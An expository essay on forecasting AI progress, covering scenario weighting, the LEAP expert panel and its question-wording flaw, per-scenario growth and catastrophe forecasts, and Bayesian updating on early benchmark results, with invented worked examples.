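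But Schneider was right about the users. In July 2001 climate modellers who wanted to estimate the probability of different amounts of warming had no official weights, so they treated 35 of the scenarios as equally likely. Equal weights depend on how the scenario writers happened to divide up the future. Only one of the five UK scenarios has a take-off, so equal weights would give it 20%. If the team had written a second take-off scenario, in which the AI was safe, the same rule would give a take-off 33%, even though nobody had learned anything new about AI.

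*Claim: Scenario planning is preferable to quantitative forecasting* (Naik, 2014) argued for putting most of the effort in AI forecasting into scenarios. Vipul Naik was studying forecasting for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. He thought surveys that ask experts for dates gave a false sense of precision, because experts' unaided guesses have a poor record, while writing a detailed scenario could force them to think about how the issues are related. He still wanted forecasters to record numbers for the near future, where they can learn from their mistakes. One reader called the choice between scenarios and quantitative forecasts a false one and asked why planners wouldn't do both.

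The record of political forecasting is mixed. Scoblic and Tetlock report that in Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts, events they called certain happened only 80% of the time. In a later tournament organised by an American intelligence research agency, Tetlock's best forecasters scored 30% better than CIA analysts who had access to classified information. However, even the best forecasters do little better than random guessing on events three to five years away, and a scenario for 2030 written in 2025 is at the far end of that range.

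Planners should therefore treat such weights as rough, but they gain little by refusing to state them. A department that spends nothing on preparing for Take-Off has judged either that the scenario is very unlikely or that preparation would be useless. Colleagues can challenge that judgement much more easily if the department writes it down.

A stronger objection to weights is that managers will plan only for the most likely scenario. One remedy is to let them work through every scenario before they see any weights. Another is to show each weight next to the scenario's possible losses. A scenario with a 10% weight and losses of £50 billion has the same expected loss, £5 billion, as one with a 50% weight and losses of £10 billion.

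### Tying scenarios to questions with answers

As a compromise, Scoblic and Tetlock propose that analysts write a cluster of short-term questions whose answers would help to show which scenario is emerging, instead of asking forecasters for the probability of a whole scenario decades away. Each question has to pass what they call the clairvoyance test, which means that someone who could see the future must be able to answer it without asking what it means. "Will China threaten American interests?" fails the test because people can disagree about what counts as a threat.

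Their example uses four RAND scenarios for China's position in 2050, called Triumphant, Ascendant, Stagnant and Imploding. To see whether the Triumphant scenario was emerging, analysts could ask whether China would control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020, or whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. They could also ask when China's state television network would overtake Voice of America in weekly audience in Africa. Forecasters give each question a probability and revise it as news arrives, so analysts can get a warning before the events themselves happen. For example, a rise from 10% to 20% in the chance of China taking the island would be a useful warning for the US Navy.

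Using a varied cluster of precise questions improves on watching the news for signposts. People who have imagined a scenario tend to see evidence for it everywhere, and a precise question leaves them less room to do so. Varying the questions also makes it harder for one dramatic event to dominate the analysis.

Choosing good questions is difficult, though. Growth above 10% was improbable even in the triumphant scenario, so a "no" would reveal very little about which scenario was emerging. Scoblic and Tetlock cite an analysis of nearly two million American diplomatic cables from the 1970s, which found that diplomats were often bad at judging which current events would prove important. They give no formula for converting a cluster of answers into scenario weights, so that step still depends on judgement.

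The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University soon tried a version of the idea. It described three ways in which technology and security might develop over five years, and *Future Indices* linked them to measures that a crowd of forecasters could predict. In 2023 the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, held a two-day workshop with four AI scenarios for 2030. The scenarios differed in how suddenly AI advanced, how many developers led the field, and whether companies and countries cooperated. Participants listed the developments most likely to lead to each scenario, matched them with possible policies, and made forecasts about them. For example, they put the chance of more than ten developers being at the forefront in 2030 at 51% or 68%, depending on policies about computer hardware. Only about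 20 people took part, and five or six answered a typical question, so one person changing their mind could have moved the result.

Questions about policies are useful to governments because, as Sarma and colleagues note, officials who know that an event has a 20% chance of happening still know little about whether a particular action would change that chance. They recommend asking forecasters how the outlook would differ under different investments, strategies or diplomatic choices.

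### From weights to one probability

Planners who have scenario weights and conditional forecasts can combine them with the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(X|S) P(S).

X is an event, such as AI reaching a milestone by 2030, and S is a scenario. P(S) is the scenario's weight, and P(X|S) is the probability of X if that scenario holds. The planner multiplies the two for each scenario and adds up the results.

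Suppose a planner has three scenarios, with slow, continued and fast progress. The numbers here are invented.

| Scenario | Weight | Chance of the milestone by 2030 in this scenario | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 30% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Continued | 50% | 15% | 7.5% |
| Fast | 20% | 70% | 14.0% |
| All three | 100% | | 22.1% |

The overall probability is about 22%. Nearly two thirds of it comes from the fast scenario, even though that scenario has the smallest weight, so the planner should check its 70% estimate most carefully. If that estimate were 50%, the total would fall to about 18%. Doubling the 2% estimate in the slow scenario would add only 0.6 percentage points.

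The single figure of 22% also leaves out differences that matter for planning. The milestone will probably arrive by 2030 in the fast scenario and almost certainly won't in the slow one. A planner who got 22% from a single middling scenario would have much less reason to prepare for two very different worlds.

The formula works only if no two of the scenarios can both happen and together they cover every possibility. "Fast progress" and "open-weight models dominate" could both come true, so a planner who treated them as separate scenarios would count some futures twice. If the three scenarios in the example covered only 90% of the probability, and their weights were scaled down to match, the milestone's overall probability could be anywhere from 20% to 30%, depending on how likely the milestone was in the remaining 10%.

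Most published sets fail this test if readers take the stories literally. The UK and CFG sets, for example, both omit futures that their authors considered possible. This is another reason to treat a weight as the probability that a scenario will be the closest match. The weights then add up to 100%, apart from any ties, but the conditional forecasts change meaning. "If the fast scenario holds" now includes futures that fall well short of the fast story but are closer to it than to the continued one. A forecaster who pictures the story exactly as written will probably overestimate the chance of the milestone.

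### The LEAP panel and its scenario question

The largest attempt to put weights on AI scenarios comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve forecasts. In June 2025 it began monthly surveys of a panel of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel, known as LEAP, and its first three surveys. The panel had 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. FRI also surveys the general public and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments.

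The first survey described three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030. A capability counted only if an AI system could perform the task about as reliably as a human professional and at no greater cost. It did not have to be in use.

| Area | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software work | AI can do about half of the jobs that take an experienced person eight hours | AI can do almost all jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
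| Research | AI writes good literature reviews but rarely solves hard problems in new ways | Automated laboratories with human assistants quickly improve existing technologies | AI does years of research in days, weeks or months |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would accept with normal editing | Novels good enough for a major prize |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do the same in any American home, as fast as most people | Also fix the plumbing, in any home in the world |
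| Experts' average answer | 28% | 49% | 23% |

In December 2030, FRI will ask the panel which scenario best matches what happened. For the survey, FRI asked the experts to predict what percentage of panellists would choose each one. It did not ask them how likely each scenario was, but when it published these results on 10 November 2025, it said that the average expert saw a 28% chance of slow progress and a 23% chance of rapid progress.

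The difference is easy to miss. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10% to choose it even if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%.

Yet she thinks rapid progress probably won't happen, so the most likely result is that only 10% of the panel will choose "rapid". She could reasonably write 20%, 26% or 10%, depending on how she understood the question.

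In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard pointed out the problem by comparing it to an election forecast. A candidate predicted to win 55% of the vote could have a 70% or 90% chance of winning, but not 55%. Bouchard also objected that the experts could not answer "none of these". By 2 December FRI had changed the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

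The correction made the report accurate, but it could not show what the experts had meant. The pseudonymous blogger titotal found in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that FRI's scoring rule rewards giving the average expected share, which is 26% in the example above. Few people would work that out in the middle of a long survey, and the scenario question took up more than three pages. David Mathers, one of the superforecasters who answered it, said he had misread it. If FRI confused a share with a probability when writing the report, many respondents probably did too.

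FRI had a sensible reason to ask about a future vote. People may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, which would leave FRI with no agreed answer for scoring a direct question about progress, whereas a vote has a definite result. The researchers also argued that asking about the group's verdict keeps a stubborn panellist's own opinion from determining their forecast. titotal suggested asking for the chance of each scenario first, then asking about the vote so that FRI had a question it could score. This would have taken the experts a few more minutes and avoided the confusion.

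A later LEAP question was clearer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts gave a median probability of 80% that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Their median date for this, if it happens by then, was 2050. Since that date is conditional, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is closer to 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, than to 50%. This is an approximation, because the two medians may come from different people.

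### Economic growth in each scenario

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used the same three scenarios and asked for probabilities. Their survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted finished, so those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. The researchers weighted the economists' answers to match the experience and location of everyone they had invited.

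On average, the economists gave slow progress 38.6%, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. The superforecasters gave slow progress 45.0% and rapid progress 12.6%. Both figures for rapid progress are well below LEAP's 23%. LEAP's wording could explain part of the gap. If forecasters expect some panellists to misjudge what happened, the share they predict for an unlikely scenario will usually be higher than its probability. But the two surveys also asked different people.

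The AI experts disagreed widely. The middle half of them gave slow progress a probability between 16.5% and 60%. A planner who used only the average would not know that many experts think slow progress is unlikely, while many others think it is the most likely scenario.

Each participant forecast the growth of the American economy, first taking everything into account and then assuming each of the three scenarios in turn. The table gives the median forecasts of average annual growth, overall and in the rapid-progress scenario.

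| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid progress | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Karger and colleagues summarise the economists' forecast under rapid progress as growth of around 4% a year. That would be a large change for a rich country, but the American economy grew that fast after the Second World War. The economists also expected the share of adults in work or looking for it to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050 in the rapid scenario. The researchers attribute about half of the fall, equivalent to roughly ten million jobs, to AI.

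The total-probability formula also works for averages, which helps explain why the overall growth forecasts look so ordinary. If the economists give rapid progress a 14% probability and expect growth of 3.3% in that case, an overall figure of 2.5% implies growth of about 2.4% in the other two scenarios. The possibility of rapid progress raises the overall forecast by only about 0.1 percentage points. This calculation is rough because the published figures are medians, while the formula applies to averages. A finance ministry that looked only at the 2.5% would miss that the same economists expected a noticeably different economy if AI advanced quickly.

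The researchers checked that each person's scenario probabilities added up to 100%, and that their forecasts for the separate scenarios were compatible with their overall forecast. They invited people whose answers failed these checks to revise them, which made little difference to the group results. Such checks can catch arithmetic errors, but consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

Asking for growth forecasts within each scenario also let the researchers find out why the experts disagreed about the long-run economy. They differed mainly over what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less over how fast AI would improve. Even if they all agreed on the scenario weights, they would still disagree a good deal about growth. In the rapid scenario, the economists' typical 80% interval for annual growth in 2045–2049 ran from 1% to 7%, which includes both slow and exceptionally fast growth.

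### Catastrophe in each scenario

In May and June 2026, LEAP asked experts to estimate the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results. The median estimates were 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid.

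The risk over the century was five times higher with rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two thirds of the risk of a catastrophe on this scale to AI, compared with roughly 30% in the slow one. The experts who explained their answers agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow that large, since some expected smaller accidents to lead to protective laws first.

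Forecasts of more familiar harms also differed between the scenarios. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. For 2031, the median forecast was $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. Assuming rapid progress, the experts gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

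A world in which AI advances rapidly probably differs in other ways that could also raise the risk of catastrophe, such as more intense competition between companies or weaker regulation. Slowing AI down therefore might not cut that risk by a factor of five. FRI says only that comparing the scenarios partly identifies the additional risk from rapid progress. Policy forecasts like those from the Metaculus workshop have the same difficulty. A government might restrict AI hardware because of a serious accident, so the worlds with restrictions could be more dangerous even if the restrictions work.

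The comparison is also harder because the scenarios describe AI in 2030, while the longest forecasts run to 2100. The 2% estimate for the slow scenario therefore has to cover futures in which progress accelerates after 2030, as well as those in which AI stays weak.

Forecasters also need to have the same condition in mind. In a pilot study with FRI, METR (2025) asked what would follow if AI progress became three times faster. The organisers carefully defined this in terms of "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing power with improvements in how efficiently AI uses it, but participants' written explanations suggested that some had understood the condition differently. Averaging all the answers would then combine forecasts about different futures.

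Very small probabilities are particularly sensitive to how a survey asks for them. Bouchard cites a 2023 FRI survey in which the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage. The median was 1 in 15 million when they answered as "1 in X" and saw examples of other rare events, such as being struck by lightning. A figure like LEAP's 0.08% could therefore have been very different in another format. The difference between the slow and rapid scenarios is probably more reliable than either number alone, because both numbers come from the same type of question.

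## Revising the weights when news comes early

The planner in the earlier example gave slow, continued and fast progress weights of 30%, 50% and 20%, and so put the chance of reaching the milestone by 2030 at about 22%. Suppose the planner also expected an AI to pass a difficult test of research skill in late 2027, but one passes it in 2026. Fast progress now looks more likely, and the planner can calculate how much more likely with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in response to evidence.

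### Bayes' rule

For each scenario, the planner estimates how likely a pass in 2026 was if that scenario held. Suppose the answers are 5% for slow progress, 20% for continued progress and 60% for fast progress. In its odds form, the rule compares two scenarios at a time:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The old odds of fast against continued progress were 20 to 50, or 0.4. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3, so the new odds are 1.2, and fast progress is now slightly more likely than continued progress. The likelihood ratio for fast against slow progress is 60/5, or 12, so those odds rise from 0.67 to 8.

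To get percentages for all three scenarios, the planner multiplies each weight by the chance of the early result and divides by the total.

| Scenario | Old weight | Chance of the early result | Weight × chance | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 30% | 5% | 1.5% | 6% |
| Continued | 50% | 20% | 10.0% | 43% |
| Fast | 20% | 60% | 12.0% | 51% |
| All three | 100% | | 23.5% | 100% |

The total, 23.5%, is the chance the planner should have given a 2026 pass before the news. If the planner keeps the old conditional forecasts of 2%, 15% and 70% for the milestone, the milestone's overall probability rises from 22% to about 42%.

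The revised weight on fast progress depends on its starting weight. A common mistake is to ignore this and conclude that fast progress is now 60% likely because the result had a 60% chance under fast progress. A planner who had given fast progress only 2% would now be at about 8%. Two planners can therefore agree on how likely the result was under each scenario and still disagree about the future.

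The new weights depend only on the ratios between the three chances, so chances of 1%, 4% and 12% would have given the same weights. But news that is improbable under every scenario is also a reason to doubt the set of scenarios.

Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes a CIA trial of this method, in which analysts judged only the likelihood ratio of each new report and a computer kept track of the odds. Zlotnick, a former CIA analyst who took part, thought the method made it easier for people to change their minds. They asked what they would expect to see if each possibility were true, so they never had to defend an earlier conclusion. Critics objected that analysts would disagree about the exact ratio. Supporters replied that analysts had disagreed less openly but just as much under the old method.

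### Weights and conditional forecasts

The rise from 22% to 42% came entirely from the change in weights. Leaving the conditional forecasts unchanged is correct only if the early result is relevant to the milestone solely as evidence of which scenario is unfolding. That is often untrue, because an AI that has already passed the test may have fewer problems left to solve before the milestone, even in the fast-progress scenario.

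Suppose the planner therefore raises the conditional forecast from 70% to 80% for the fast scenario and from 15% to 20% for the continued one. The overall probability becomes about 50% with the new weights. With the old weights, the same changes would have raised it only from 22% to 27%.

Making both changes can mean counting the same news twice. A planner can check for this by splitting the original 70%, which was an average over fast futures in which an AI passed the test in 2026 and fast futures in which none did. The early pass had a 60% chance in the fast scenario. If the milestone is 80% likely with an early pass, it must be 55% likely without one, because 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 55% = 70%. A planner who thinks 55% is too low for a fast future without an early pass therefore cannot consistently use 80% for one with it.

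Some news both signals progress and affects it, which makes the likelihood ratio harder to judge. Zlotnick's example is from 1962, when President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting missiles in Cuba. Kennedy gave the warnings to deter the Soviet leaders, which should have lowered the odds of missiles. An analyst applying the rule mechanically would instead raise the odds, because Kennedy was more likely to give such warnings if missiles were on their way.

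AI planners would face the same problem if a government restricted the sale of advanced chips because officials feared rapid progress. The restriction would be more likely in a fast scenario, but it could also slow progress. Zlotnick suggests the more direct approach of asking what the odds would be now if they had been even before the announcement. The answer can serve as the likelihood ratio.

### Unreliable tests

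The calculation so far assumes that the test measures something that differs between the scenarios. It may not, because the developer could have trained the AI on very similar questions, or the test could measure a narrow skill that has little to do with research.

Suppose there is an even chance that the test is uninformative, in which case the early result had a 30% chance under every scenario. For fast progress, the planner averages 60% and 30% to get a 45% chance of the early result. The same averaging gives 25% for continued progress and 17.5% for slow progress. The weight on fast progress then rises from 20% to only about 34%, and the chance of the milestone to about 31%.

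The early result is also slight evidence that the test is uninformative. A pass in 2026 had a 30% chance if the test was uninformative and a 23.5% chance if it was informative, so the probability that it is uninformative rises from 50% to 56%. Planners can therefore reasonably be more suspicious of surprising results, up to a point. Zlotnick warns that analysts who doubted that the Soviet Union would send missiles to Cuba also doubted the refugees who reported seeing them. A planner who rejects every surprising report for being surprising will never change the weights.

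People disagree, for example, about how reliable METR's time horizons are. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* reports that the research writer Nathan Witkin thinks it is "impossible to draw meaningful conclusions" from them. A planner who gives that view a 50% chance of being right should respond to a record time horizon much as in the calculation above.

Even people who trust the measure have to allow for noise. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at a 50% success rate would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In February METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from five hours for its predecessor less than three months earlier. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contained few tasks that long. Cotra, who had by then joined METR, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that she did not take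 the 12 hours literally. She relied more on other evidence. For example, the model had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and AI agents had written a web browser, a job that would take a person weeks or months.

The same evidence can justify a large change in one forecast and almost none in another. Cotra decided her time-horizon forecast was far too low and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. But she kept her 10% probability that AI would fully automate AI research in 2026, because full automation would also require skills such as research judgement. Other forecasters had told her in January that 10% seemed a bit high, and the news made her more comfortable with it.

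### Results with the same cause

A few weeks after the first result, an AI passes a second test, which had the same 5%, 20% and 60% chances of being passed in the three scenarios. Applying Bayes' rule again raises the probability of fast progress from 51% to 78%, which would be correct if the two results were independent within each scenario.

Two early results usually aren't independent evidence. If the same new training method produced both, the second was likely under every scenario once the first had happened. Suppose the chances of the second result, given the first, were 90%, 92% and 95% under the three scenarios, with the highest under fast progress. The weight on fast progress would then rise only from 51% to 52%. The planner should ask how surprising the second result was to someone who already knew about the first.

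Much of the news about AI comes from shared causes. A single model release can lead to record scores on a dozen benchmarks, praise from early users and shorter timelines from several forecasters. Those forecasters may be reacting to benchmark results that the planner has already counted.

Zlotnick describes a less obvious kind of dependence. A large country threatens a small neighbour many times and then moves troops to the border. By then the analyst has seen so many threats that the only believable peaceful explanation is a campaign of extreme pressure. Troop movements are almost as likely in such a campaign as before an invasion, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1, even though in hindsight they look like strong evidence of the invasion that followed.

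Something similar could happen after a year of impressive results in computer programming. The planner may come to think that even if AI progress is not fast in general, AI is unusually good at programming. Another programming record would then hardly be evidence of fast general progress, but a similar advance in laboratory science would be.

### Selective reporting and silence

Companies choose which results to announce, and journalists choose which announcements to cover. Suppose an AI might have passed any of five tests early in 2026, each independently with a 5% chance under slow progress, 20% under continued progress and 60% under fast progress, and that the planner would hear only about successes. A planner who hears of one success, and doesn't know how the other tests went, learns only that the AI passed at least one of the five. The chance of that was 23% under slow progress, 67%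 under continued progress and 99% under fast progress. The weight on fast progress therefore rises to about 33%, well short of the 51% that a success would justify if there had been only one test.

If the planner then learns that the AIs failed the other four tests, the weight on fast progress falls to about 5%, far below where it started, because someone who expected fast progress should have expected about three passes. It therefore helps to ask how many other results could have made the news, and to look for disappointing ones. Redwood Research does this in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering), which lists both striking evidence of progress and evidence from the same period against shorter timelines.

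An event that fails to happen is also news, although nobody announces it. Under the three scenarios, the chances that 2026 would end without a pass on the original test were 95%, 80% and 40%. If it had ended that way, the probability of fast progress would have dropped from 20% to about 10%, and the probability of the milestone from 22% to about 16%.

That calculation assumes that the planner would have heard about a pass. If a company would keep a pass secret half the time, hearing nothing lowers the weight on fast progress only to about 16%. This matters most when judging how much AI is speeding up AI research, which people outside the leading companies may be unable to see.

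American intelligence agencies had a similar problem before India tested nuclear weapons in 1998. They reported no indication that India would test soon. In his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, the former CIA analyst Richards Heuer says that anyone about to write "there is no evidence that" should first ask whether they could realistically expect to see any. If India was hiding its preparations, the lack of visible ones was only weak evidence that it would not test.

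Some corrections make an update larger. For example, a vague description of the news can hide how surprising it was. Suppose the AI passed the test in January 2026, and the chances of it passing that early were 0.5%, 3% and 20% in the three scenarios. The weight on fast progress should then rise to about 71%, not 51%. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports experiments and market data in which people made too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence. A planner should therefore not assume that caution always means moving less.

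### Why expected updates average to zero

Before 2026 began, the planner could have worked out both possible outcomes for the original test. There was a 23.5% chance of an early pass, which would take fast progress to 51%, and a 76.5% chance of no pass, which would take it to a little over 10%. The average of these is

0.235 × 51.1% + 0.765 × 10.5% = 20%,

exactly the starting weight. This is always true of someone who follows Bayes' rule. If the average future probability were higher than today's, the forecaster would already have a reason to raise today's. Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

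The planner can still predict the likely direction of the next change. Here, fast progress will probably lose weight, because an early pass is unlikely. That loss would be small, while an early pass would raise the weight by much more, so the expected change is zero.

*Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) applies this to fears that AI will cause a catastrophe. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had noticed that many people became more worried each time a better model appeared, even when they had expected the improvement. In his example, written before GPT-5 existed, someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be frighteningly capable. They would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if GPT-6 is that capable and 10% if it isn't, so their estimate today should be 42%. That estimate will probably rise by 8 points, but there is a 20% chance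 that it will fall by 32.

People may give a low estimate of the risk from AI today because future models feel unreal to them, then panic when they can use one. Carlsmith thinks this happened to him. A friend had remarked that intelligent agents would soon be living in simulations, and Carlsmith agreed. Months later, researchers put 25 AI characters in a simulated town, and he felt his beliefs shift although nothing unexpected had happened. In 2021 he had put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that anyone would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65%. This implied a risk of only about 8% if the AI existed. When he imagined facing such a machine, he realised he would be much more frightened than an 8% risk would suggest, and he soon more than doubled the 5%.

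### Revising in the same direction every time

Forecasters who keep moving their timelines in the same direction invite the criticism that they should have seen the pattern and made the whole change at once. The zero-average rule only partly supports this criticism.

A rational forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, which limits how likely a large rise can be. As Carlsmith explains, nobody should think there is more than a 1 in *x* chance that their probability for something will ever become *x* times as large, because the average would then be above today's figure. A forecaster who goes from 10% to 20%, then 40%, then 80% has made a rise that had at most a 1 in 8 chance at the start. That is a reason to suspect bias, but not proof of it. When many forecasters make the same move, they are mostly reacting to the same events,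 so their revisions are not independent evidence of bias.

A long run of revisions in one direction can also be rational. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and if there is no waterfall, there will be a sign after one mile saying so. One waterfall in ten is deadly, so the risk of death is 8%. There is an 80% chance that no sign will appear, in which case the risk will rise to 10%. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably safe is in the same position and should expect to become more worried for a while. But the predictable increase is only 2 percentage points. Anyone who jumps to 50% when no sign appears has either learned something else or started with the wrong estimate.

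Forecasts of dates drift for a different reason. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, whatever has happened before. The median is always about six and a half years away, so every year without AGI moves the forecast date a year later. Each postponement is balanced by the 10% chance that AGI would have arrived that year, though critics will see a forecaster who keeps postponing the prediction.

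Forecasters may also have to learn how the thing they are forecasting behaves. In *Learning about the Long Run*, Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2024) studied professional forecasts of interest rates and official American forecasts of economic growth. The forecasts were biased, and past revisions helped to predict their errors. The economists showed that people who followed Bayes' rule perfectly could produce all these patterns if they did not know the true model of the economy and found it hard to learn. An earlier presentation by Farmer and colleagues adds that a pattern obvious afterwards may have been very difficult to detect at the time.

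AI forecasters are in a similar position, because they have only a few years of data from which to judge whether progress is steady or accelerating. This excuses some revisions in the same direction, but after several of them, a forecaster should take more seriously the possibility that the underlying model is wrong.

Some revisions correct mistakes and have little to do with news. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project said that improvements to its model had moved its median for fully automated coding by roughly three to five years since AI 2027. These improvements affected its views more than new evidence did. A forecaster who finds an error should correct it in full, even if the change looks inconsistent. Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and adopting the better number rather than staying close to the old one.

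### Testing for excess movement

A forecaster can also go wrong by changing direction too often. A reader of Carlsmith's essay calculated that someone who follows Bayes' rule has less than a 0.5% chance of going from 20% to 30% confidence and back ten times in a row. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) gives a general test based on this idea that doesn't require judging what each piece of news meant.

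The test compares two quantities. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a forecaster's probability:

movement = (p₁ − p₀)² + (p₂ − p₁)² + …

Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero when the forecaster is certain. For anyone who follows Bayes' rule, average movement must equal the average fall in uncertainty, so people should change their minds, on average, only as much as they learn.

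An early pass would raise the planner's weight on fast progress by 31 percentage points and make the planner less certain. No pass would lower the weight by about 10 points and make the planner more certain. Movement, measured as the square of the change in the weight, would be 0.096 in the first case and 0.009 in the second. Weighted by the chances of the two outcomes, movement and the fall in uncertainty both average 0.030, so the planner's weight meets the requirement that the two be equal.

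Once a question has an answer, no uncertainty is left, so total movement should on average equal the uncertainty at the start, which is 0.25 for a forecaster who began at 50%. But a single forecaster can exceed that average by bad luck. In their 2019 working version, Augenblick and Rabin proved that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% has at most a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.07, which takes 23 swings of 30 points to reach. They suspect the true limit is closer to 1.31, or about 15 such swings. The test works much better on many questions at once. On nearly 300 questions about world politics, it showed that forecasters moved 20% more than they should have.

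Comparing a forecaster's total movement with their starting uncertainty is a poor way to catch someone who always revises in the same direction. A forecaster who goes from 10% to 100% in steps of 10 points has a total movement (the sum of the squared changes) of 0.09, which equals the starting uncertainty, so they pass the test. Carlsmith's limit is more useful in that case, since a rational forecaster at 10% has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 100%.

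The test also doesn't work on someone who publishes only an average date. Augenblick and Rabin show that a rational forecaster could produce any sequence of averages, however erratic, if nobody knows how wide the range of possible values is. A jump from 2032 to 2045 and back is very strange for a forecaster who was almost sure of the 2030s, but less so for one who thought AGI might take a thousand years. AI forecasters who want others to be able to check them should therefore keep publishing their probability of AGI by a fixed date, such as 2035.

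### Deciding in advance what news will mean

After an event, people can easily explain why it fits what they already believed. Planners can guard against this by writing down in advance how likely an event is under each scenario.

*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) describes a simple method, developed for the CIA, for weighing evidence against competing hypotheses. The analyst draws a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, then takes one piece of evidence at a time and judges how well it fits each hypothesis. Intelligence agencies adopted the method to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for a favoured answer (Dhami et al., 2019).

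Analysts work across the rows to find diagnostic evidence, which helps to tell the hypotheses apart. A high temperature shows that a patient is ill but not which illness it is. Heuer found that much of the evidence for an analyst's favourite explanation usually fits the others equally well. He also suggested putting a probability in each cell, which makes the table a list of likelihood ratios. The table below uses invented numbers for the three AI scenarios, and its last two columns give the likelihood ratio of fast to continued progress.

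| Possible event in the next year | Slow | Continued | Fast | Ratio if it happens | Ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI sets a new benchmark record | 95% | 98% | 99% | 1.01 | 0.5 |
| Companies spend more on data centres than the year before | 60% | 90% | 97% | 1.08 | 0.3 |
| A widely used AI keeps learning new skills after its release | 5% | 15% | 50% | 3.3 | 0.6 |

A new benchmark record should hardly change the weights, even though it will get more attention than almost anything else in the table. A fall in spending on data centres would be much more informative than another rise. The best signpost for fast progress is AI that keeps learning, because this is much more likely to appear in the fast scenario than in the others.

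Unlike Bayes' rule, Heuer's method has analysts try to disprove each hypothesis and favour the one with the least evidence against it. This guards against endlessly collecting support for a favourite, but it ignores how likely each hypothesis was at the start. It also suits scenarios less well than past events, because news can seldom disprove a scenario for 2030. After the early result, the slow-progress scenario still had a weight of 6%, which could matter a great deal to a department deciding whether to cancel a programme.

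Steve Newman set out signposts of this kind in January 2025, in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*. In his slow scenario, AI has not transformed the world by 2035, while in his fast one, AGI could arrive around the end of 2028 if almost everything goes right. He expected the fast path to bring at least one fundamentally new technique a year, and AI agents that could stay on course through tasks lasting several hours. He also stated what disappointing results would mean, and warned that slow adoption by businesses would not be strong evidence of slow technical progress. But some of his signposts, such as whether a new model "consistently wows people", would fail Scoblic and Tetlock's clairvoyance test, because a committed believer and a committed sceptic could both claim to have been right.

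In a 2025 pilot, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters for the chance that AI progress would become three times faster before 2029, and how various test results would change their estimates. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When asked to assume that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the experts gave a median of 20.5% and the superforecasters gave 18%.

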